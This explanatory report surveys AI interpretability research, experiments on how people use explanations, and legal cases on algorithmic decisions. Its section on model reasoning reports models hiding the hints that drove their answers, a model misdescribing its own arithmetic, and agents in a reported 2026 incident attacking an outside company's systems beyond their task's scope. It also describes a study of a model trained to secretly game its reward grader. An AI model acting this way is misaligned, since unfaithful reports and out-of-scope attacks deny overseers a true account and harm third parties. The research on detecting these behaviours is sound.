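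Sampling error can't account for a rise from 1.7% to 70%, because the margin on a sample of 500 is only about 4 points. The standard for "one main meaning" is a bigger concern. One neuron in the essay responds to "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself", which is one meaning only if a chain of associations counts. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the definition too loose and said several of the examples still look like mixtures to him. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied a stricter test to individual weights, and at most 1.5% of those in ordinary networks passed. Weights and neurons are different, but the contrast suggests that the results depend heavily on how strict the test is.

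A fair way to test the V-shape account would be to give the description to someone who has never seen the images that activate the neuron most, and ask that person to predict its response to new images. The language-model audit is preliminary, and Cammarata has promised a technical paper.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is easy to read, but it is itself an output, and a model can produce a plausible reason that had no influence on its answer.

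Researchers test whether a model's explanation reports what influenced its answer by changing something in the prompt that they know affects the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct choice was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models justified the wrong answers with reasons drawn from the question. The researchers read 426 of these justifications, and only one mentioned what had biased the model.

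Models trained to reason in writing do better, but not reliably. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

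At these rates, a model's admission that it used a hint is much more informative than its failure to mention one. Suppose half of a model's answers depend on a hint, and the model mentions the hint in 25% of those cases and in no others. A mention then shows that the answer depended on the hint, while the absence of one lowers the probability of that only from 50% to 43%.

A model can easily use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down. But the evaluation group METR (2025) found that when models needed several difficult steps to use a clue, their written reasoning nearly always revealed it. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy as evidence of a long plan than of a quick bias. Circuit tracing showed that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum,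 the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Investigators have used AI agents' written reasoning to understand a real incident. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. This ruled out a misunderstanding of the task's limits by that agent. But there was so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

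### Whether understanding is keeping up

Horvitz and West warned in *Science* in June 2026 that understanding of AI is falling behind its capability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, raised a similar concern in September. According to Axios, he wrote that auditing the company's models is "starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

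The case for optimism about interpretability rests partly on existing findings. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* cites readable circuits and orderly structure in language and image models, and Chicago Booth reports that teams have removed circuits behind biased outputs without damaging a model's overall performance. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this view. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The researchers trained a model to secretly pursue the goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then challenged four teams to discover that goal. Three teams succeeded with tools that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders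 contributed.

AI tools are also speeding up the work, as the new reading of GPT-2 XL suggests. If they keep improving along with the models they examine, the gap between what models can do and how well people understand them may not keep growing. But GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and nobody has shown that explaining most of its neurons lets engineers predict its behaviour. Safety depends on such predictions, and progress in making them is harder to measure than progress in labelling a model's parts.

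### Finding a clue and certifying safety

A method that explains a quarter of prompts can be valuable to an investigator looking for a clue, who needs only one true discovery and can discard the failures. The same method can be nearly useless for certifying that a model has no dangerous behaviour, because that requires showing that nothing important is missing.

Labelling every neuron would not be enough either, because a neuron can play a different role when others are active. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a plan could involve far more than two neurons.

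Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes than try to explain an opaque model. This avoids unfaithful explanations, but testing can miss rare failures. If a model passes all n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be one in 10,000, or 100 failures a day for a system that handles a million requests a day. This limit holds only if the tests resemble real use. A failure that occurs only after a particular phrase may never appear in a random sample.

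An explanation can help engineers choose what to test, even if it comes from a method that is often wrong. If a saliency map for a hospital's network highlights the watermark of one X-ray machine, engineers can edit the watermark out of a thousand scans and count how many predictions change. That count doesn't depend on the map.

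## Experiments on what people do with explanations

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. Researchers test this by measuring whether people can predict what the model will do, whether they notice its mistakes, whether they make better decisions, and whether they trust it.

An explanation can improve one of these and harm another. A loan officer who has memorized the points score can predict every refusal, but may stop looking for applicants whom the score treats badly. Trust is hard to compare with the other three. According to *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 studies, researchers often measure reliance by what people do, but usually measure trust by asking people about it. People may therefore report more trust in a model without following its advice more often.

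### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some participants could see the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

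In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. They said they had slightly more confidence in it than people with the opaque eight-feature model had in theirs, but they followed it no more closely. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

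The researchers also made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see this weight corrected the error less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. People who could see the weights had also just guessed the model's high prediction, which may have pulled their estimates upwards. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and visible weights no longer made a significant difference. In the fourth, a warning that the apartment was unusual had the same effect. Both remedies are simple, but they only removed the disadvantage of seeing the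 weights. Seeing them did not make people better at catching the model's mistakes in any of the four experiments.

### Advice that is sometimes wrong

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in almost all earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI alone would have done better still, so people could improve just by agreeing with it more often. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and a third group also saw an explanation, such as the words that LIME had picked out as most influential.

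On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its answer reached 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations written by a person instead of generated by LIME didn't significantly help with the reviews either. On the other tasks, explanations also made no significant difference.

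The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a loss of about five percentage points on the other eight would cancel a gain of one point on those 42. On book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily see its mistakes.

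Medical training doesn't solve the problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
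|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 |
| Deliberately biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps showed such models relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density. To recognise the fault, a clinician had to work out that low bone density was a sign of age and that the model was therefore using age to diagnose pneumonia.

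The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, a gain that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit. It does show that clinicians don't reliably catch a biased model even when a heat map shows them the evidence.

### What held up in later reviews

The finding that explanations add little to an AI's advice has held up well. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. Advice with an explanation improved people's performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help at all. This means that the average person with such advice did better than about 70% of people without it. Adding an explanation to advice that people already had improved performance by only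 0.09 standard deviations, which puts the average person ahead of about 54% of those who saw the advice alone. (With no effect, the figure would be 50%.)

Even that estimate may be too high, because the benefit was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with the highest. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, similar past examples and counterfactuals, which describe a change to the case that would reverse the prediction.

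Medical imaging shows the same pattern. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone and 87.7% with the AI's predictions, a statistically significant gain. When they also saw heat maps, their accuracy was 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

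Explanations do not reliably produce trust either. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.19 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust. It also describes a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool to calculate their carbon footprints. They trusted the tool largely because researchers, not a company, had built it, and a detailed account of the calculations made little difference.

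A weak effect on trust isn't necessarily a failure. Rudin and colleagues argue that a readable model should let people decide whether to trust it, and a reader who discovers a serious flaw should trust it less.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can generate a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates eight exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that most of them could not solve. Each problem came with an AI's answer, and half of these answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly.

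| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this conclusion only for the one-sided argument, which increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Presenting arguments for and against gave the best results on wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 of these, so the 7-point improvement has a margin of error of about 14 points.

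The ratings suggest that asking people which explanation they prefer is an unreliable way to judge explanations. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, even though a different model had written that argument after seeing the answer.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer evidence of over-reliance, meaning that people follow advice when they shouldn't. The researchers asked 308 people difficult factual questions and varied what came with the AI's answer. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation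 contradicted itself, though only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In the experiment, 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases, with or without advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only GPT-4's diagnosis. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, gave no significant benefit. When the top diagnosis and its justification were both wrong, radiologists still chose that diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for such errors in the other two formats.

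Part of the benefit of step-by-step explanations may have come from better diagnoses. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it explained its steps and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When it gave a list, its first choice was right in 65%. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step explanations had no significant advantage. But that comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness found an advantage.

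### What the reader needs to know

Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehensibility, so even a perfectly faithful explanation can fail. To understand a transparent model, readers need background knowledge to reason about what it shows. Developers who call a model interpretable often assume readers with technical training and knowledge of the field.

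Consider an invented decision tree that a hospital uses for patients with pneumonia:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is blood urea above 7 mmol/L? | Go to 2 | Go to 3 |
| 2. Is the patient 65 or older? | Admit | Go to 3 |
| 3. Does the patient take 30 or more breaths a minute? | Admit | Send home |

A 58-year-old with a urea level of 9 who takes 24 breaths a minute goes home. The patient can follow all three steps without knowing what urea is. Sokol and Vogt cite research showing that people tend to take the question at the top of a tree as the most important, so this patient might think the hospital had ignored the worst test result. In this tree, however, high urea alone never leads to admission, while fast breathing always does.

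A doctor knows that dehydration or long-standing kidney disease can also raise urea, and can judge whether that matters here. The doctor may also object that the tree doesn't use blood oxygen. But the table doesn't show what happens when the blood test hasn't been done. The hospital's engineer knows that the database records a missing test as zero, which leads to the "no" branch at the first question. The engineer can check every path through the tree but can't tell whether 7 is a sensible limit.

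Software can do some of the reasoning for them. Sokol and Vogt point out that comparing two neighbouring end points of a tree yields a counterfactual, which for this patient would be "The tree would have recommended admission if you were taking 30 or more breaths a minute." The patient can understand that sentence, but a doctor still has to decide whether 30 is a safe threshold for coming back.

Sokol and Vogt didn't test their argument on people, but the apartment experiments support it. Participants could see that each bathroom added $350,000, and they used this to predict the model's output. Many still didn't conclude that the model would overprice an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

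Transparency isn't necessary for every purpose. Sokol and Vogt accept that querying an opaque model can yield a true counterfactual for one case.

### Designs that helped

If readers need different things, it makes sense to let them ask questions. Afroogh and colleagues describe a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, selected from 165 articles. Hoffman sorted their explanations into seven categories. The simplest point out basic features of a case, and others show examples of success or failure, the AI's reasoning or the causes of its mistakes. Two more, exploration and interactive adaptation, involve more activity by the user. Interactive adaptation contributed most to users' understanding, but developers used it least. These systems predate the widespread use of chatbots, so interaction is probably more common now.

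Feedback may matter as much as interaction. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared a person working with an AI to whichever of the two was better alone. Only ten told participants the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the pair did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. When they had both, the pair did 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

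This is plausible, since people who find out when the AI was wrong can learn which explanations to doubt. But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies may explain the difference. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the explanations contributed. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants received feedback after every answer and outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

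Explanations can also help people decide when to delegate a task to an AI. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made predictions in their own field and could delegate any of them. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively.

An explanation can help when the AI is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* tested people without medical training on radiology reports. In some cases, people who saw the AI's explanation of its wrong answer answered correctly, while people working without the AI got it wrong. The researchers think explanations encouraged people to reflect on their own judgement.

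Other positive results are less informative. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often, even a misleading explanation, will improve accuracy.

*PaperTrail* (2026) summarises experiments on designs that make people check more carefully. Highlighting uncertain words or withholding a direct answer reduced over-reliance, but these measures often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them tell good advice from bad. Simple, permanent disclaimers sometimes worked. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reports that showing several types of explanation at once can increase mental effort.

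### Volunteers, low stakes and short sessions

Most of these experiments differ considerably from real work. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid online participants between $1 and $2.50 each, regardless of how accurate their estimates were. Bansal and colleagues paid for correct answers, but participants spent only 13 minutes on average judging reviews. Jabbour's and Spitzer's participants were clinicians, but no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The typical study that Berger and colleagues examined had a single session with about 30 cases and no practice.

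It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. A doctor who used the same model for a year might learn that it overdiagnoses pneumonia in old people, but might also grow used to agreeing with it and stop looking at the heat maps.

Researchers also choose how often the AI is wrong, and this can change which explanation appears best. In Palod and colleagues' study, a one-sided argument led people to accept 13.6 percentage points more of the right answers and 3.8 points more of the wrong ones. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would accept about 122 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones for every 1,000 answers it gave. The argument would then be worth showing unless accepting a wrong answer did over 30 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A difference in harm that large is unlikely for homework but may well exist for a cancer diagnosis.

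## Cases from courts, lenders and hospitals

Decisions by courts, lenders and hospitals can send someone to prison or deny them a loan, while the experiments with explanations had no such consequences. Cases from these institutions usually become public because someone sued or a researcher gained access to records, so they are poor evidence of how often things go wrong. They are more useful for learning what people want to know once a decision affects them, and which complaints remain after someone has explained the model.

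### A secret score at a sentencing hearing

*State v. Loomis* (2016), a leading American ruling, concerned COMPAS, the commercial score of reoffending risk. Wisconsin prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing a traffic officer. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge referred to the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. The developer treated the weights behind the score as a trade secret.

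Loomis complained that he could not check the score's accuracy, that it described groups of offenders rather than him, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers used to calculate the score, which came from public records and from Loomis himself, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required every score to come with a written warning about the secret weights, the reliance on group data, concerns about racial disparities, and the lack of any validation on Wisconsin's population.

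Checking the answers is much less useful than checking the score. Loomis could check only his answers, like a loan applicant who can confirm that the lender recorded a missed payment but can't find out that it lowered the score by three points. Publishing the weights would have dealt with that complaint but not with his other two. The score would still have been a prediction from what happened to other people, as every statistical score is, however readable. The weights would also have shown how much his sex affected the score, but the court would still have had to decide whether sex may count. It accepted the use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate, a justification that nobody could have found in the weights.

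Judges have their own reasons to want an explanation. Deeks (2019), in *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI*, points out that the sentencing judge is the main user of risk scores, has to give reasons for the sentence and worries about reversal on appeal. A judge who reads Wisconsin's warning learns that the score may be wrong but not in which direction to adjust it. For example, Rudin notes that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to combine the score with the seriousness of the crime without knowing how much weight either deserves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know about the omission, which a published formula would make obvious.

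### Mistakes in the answers

Calculating a COMPAS score takes more than 130 items of information, and people make mistakes when they enter them. Rudin assumes an error rate of 1% per item. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

compared with about 3% for a model with three inputs. The comparison slightly flatters the short model, because one wrong answer among 130 may barely change the score, while one wrong answer among three may well reverse the result. On the other hand, a defendant can check three inputs in a minute and see exactly what a mistake has done.

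The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described a case of this kind in the *New York Times* in 2017. A parole board in New York had refused to release Glenn Rodriguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, after he received a high COMPAS score. His right to check the inputs, which had reassured the court in Wisconsin, was of little use to him. He found a wrong answer on his form, but without the weights he couldn't show how much it had raised the score, and he failed to get it corrected. The board released him at a later hearing.

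### A rule that anyone can follow

Rudin reports that a list of three rules predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced it from records in Florida. The first rule that fits a person applies:

| Person | Prediction for the next two years |
|---|---|
| Man aged 18 to 20 | Arrest |
| Aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences | Arrest |
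| More than three earlier offences | Arrest |
| Anyone else | No arrest |

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found a similar result in 2018. On Florida data, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions about 67%. On these data, at least, COMPAS's secrecy and extra questions did not make it more accurate. Rudin thinks the main obstacle to simple rules is commercial, since it is hard to see how a company could make money from one.

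A defence lawyer who reads the list can immediately object that it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 40-year-old with three earlier offences. The pattern arises because police arrest young men more often than other people. But anyone who uses the list to decide whom to detain treats youth as a reason for detention, while a judge may see it as a reason for leniency.

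Selbst and Barocas distinguish two problems that people usually treat as one when they call for explanations. A rule is inscrutable if people can't understand how it works, and the remedy is to describe it. If they understand how it works but it makes no sense to them, the rule is nonintuitive, and they need an account of why it is what it is. Selbst and Barocas argue that American credit law and the EU's data protection law deal almost entirely with inscrutability. An institution could therefore comply without showing that its rule is defensible.

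The COMPAS risk score is inscrutable to a defendant because it is secret. Choosing shoe advertisements by what people eat at breakfast is nonintuitive, because it is hard to see why breakfast would predict which shoes someone buys. The CORELS rule list is neither inscrutable nor nonintuitive, since people can follow it and have a fair idea why it works, but it may still be wrong to hold someone in jail because of what it predicts.

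The best-known complaint about COMPAS also concerns justification. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among Florida defendants who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both races. Researchers then showed that an imperfect score can't generally satisfy both standards when the groups have different rearrest rates.

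ProPublica also fitted its own model to the scores and inferred from it that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin rejects this inference because the substitute model may use different features from the original. The error rates don't depend on the inference, since anyone can calculate them from the scores and the outcomes. But even a complete description of COMPAS would not settle which standard of fairness should take priority.

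### Refusal notices in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its specific reasons or explain how to ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, has applied this requirement to complex models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) concluded that lenders cannot simply tick boxes on the regulator's sample form if the reasons listed there are not the real ones.

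The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The Act and the regulation that implements it still require lenders with opaque models to give reasons, but these lenders no longer have the regulator's published view of how that duty applies to them.

Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a notice can list "length of residence" without specifying whether it was too long or too short. A lender that uses a scoring system must name the factors that actually affected the decision, even when the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. The lender has to disclose what Selbst and Barocas call a nonintuitive rule, but doesn't have to justify it.

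Suppose a loan applicant missed a payment last spring, owes 30% of annual income and opened the account 18 months ago. Under the three-line score from the start of the report, the applicant gets 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 points, and the lender refuses the loan. One way to choose the reasons for the refusal notice is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average. If 20% of applicants have missed a payment and 30% have young accounts, the averages are 0.6 and 0.3 points. The applicant is 2.4 points above average for the missed payment and 0.7 for the young account, so the lender would list the missed payment first.

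Both reasons are accurate, and their order is stable because the score is fixed. With an opaque model and correlated features, the order could depend on a random seed. An applicant who sees the whole score also learns that waiting six months is enough, because without the point for account age the total would be 3 and the lender would approve the loan. The applicant can understand all of this and still ask why the age of an account should count.

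### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's credit insufficient. When CK asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet answered that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it refused to say more because of trade secrets. The information it supplied included a score that showed very good credit. The Vienna court handling the case therefore had an explanation that lacked detail and also seemed to contradict the decision.

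That court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need: the personal data used, the formula, the value given to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check this information.

By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A model's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. For a credit profile, it may be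 enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

The judges derived all this from the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their side and contest the decision. Most people couldn't read the expert's list, but a specialist could use it to verify the score. A sentence such as "We would have accepted you if you had lived at this address for three years" is easy to read, but CK can't check it. The ruling partly makes up for this by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to show the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with EU law.

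A true and readable explanation might still have left CK with a grievance. The expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind the score. Applicants who learn that they would have been approved if they were younger or of a different sex know how the decision was made but cannot act on it.

Górski (2026) therefore argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the legal right to an explanation should include a justification. If a borrower learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal, the important question is whether the lender may count age that way. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and what makes it acceptable. EU law already sets a standard for what makes a credit assessment acceptable. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information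 about a person's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan. Górski's reading of the right is still a proposal, because the CJEU required the company in CK's case to explain its principles but did not require it to defend them.

### When the European duties apply

The EU's AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems, but the EU has postponed many of them. These are the main dates:

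| Duty | Who receives the information | Start |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: explain automated decisions | The person affected | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive: explain automated credit assessments | The borrower | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13: make high-risk systems clear enough to interpret and use properly | The organisation using the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86: explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision | The person affected | Formally 2 August 2026 |

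Article 13 takes effect on two dates, one for each kind of high-risk system. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, law enforcement, essential services and the courts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The later date applies to products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set both dates in July 2026. A system already in use when the rules take effect is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

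The July regulation did not change Article 86. But the article covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems don't apply until December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right to an explanation will have little practical effect before then.

Article 86, on the right to explanation, will also cover fewer people than its title suggests. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right, so Górski argues that borrowers who are refused credit must rely on the Consumer Credit Directive. That directive also lets borrowers ask for a person to review the decision. Article 86 will often not cover patients either, because most diagnostic software counts as a medical device rather than an Annex III system.

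A lender that uses LIME or SHAP to explain an opaque model may have trouble meeting any of these duties. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that people can't draw definite conclusions from such explanations of single decisions unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for similar cases. It judges current methods unsuitable for high-risk uses under the AI Act. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes accompanying such explanations with cards that could help developers comply with Article 13.

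### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London makes a respectable case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that hospitals should judge a model by its tested accuracy and reliability at a defined task, and should not give up accuracy to get an explanation. He compares this to how doctors judge some drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both because patients improved.

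Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats can precede sudden death. In a trial reported in 1989, patients who took two of these drugs were more than twice as likely to die as those who took a placebo.

Comparing models with drugs holds models to a high standard. Drug trials measure whether patients do better, while most tests of models measure only whether their predictions are correct. Aspirin also works in much the same way in every hospital, whereas a model's performance depends on how a hospital treats its patients and records their data, so good results in one hospital may not carry over to another.

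Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of explanations. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), they note that a heat map shows which part of an X-ray influenced a network, but not whether the network responded to, for example, signs of pneumonia or an irrelevant detail of the image. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to what they would have looked for. They recommend thorough validation instead, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors. The experiment in which heat maps failed to protect clinicians from biased models supports this view.

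Rudin agrees about heat maps. In one of her examples, the map of evidence that a photo shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map of evidence that it shows a flute. But she concludes instead that hospitals should use models that staff can read. Staff can then notice a faulty rule, as the pneumonia researchers did when they found that asthma seemed to protect patients. They can also allow for facts that aren't in the database, which is difficult if they don't know what the model has already taken into account.

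Ghassemi and her co-authors criticise explanations of opaque models, so Rudin can accept most of what they say. Her main disagreement is with London, and it matters only where the readable model is less accurate. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, accept that readable models can be less accurate in medicine. They would rather have hospitals openly accept the lower accuracy than rely on post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold". There is also some doubt about how often staff would catch errors. The pneumonia researchers were looking for faults before anyone used the model, whereas people who saw the weights of the apartment-price model were no better at noticing its mistakes.

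### The sepsis alarm

Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, supplied them with a proprietary model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it although there was little independent evidence that it worked. In a study published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the model's was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

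At the threshold the hospital used, these were the results for every 1,000 stays:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven out of eight alarms were false. Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model before using it. A different threshold would have changed the numbers in the table but not the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

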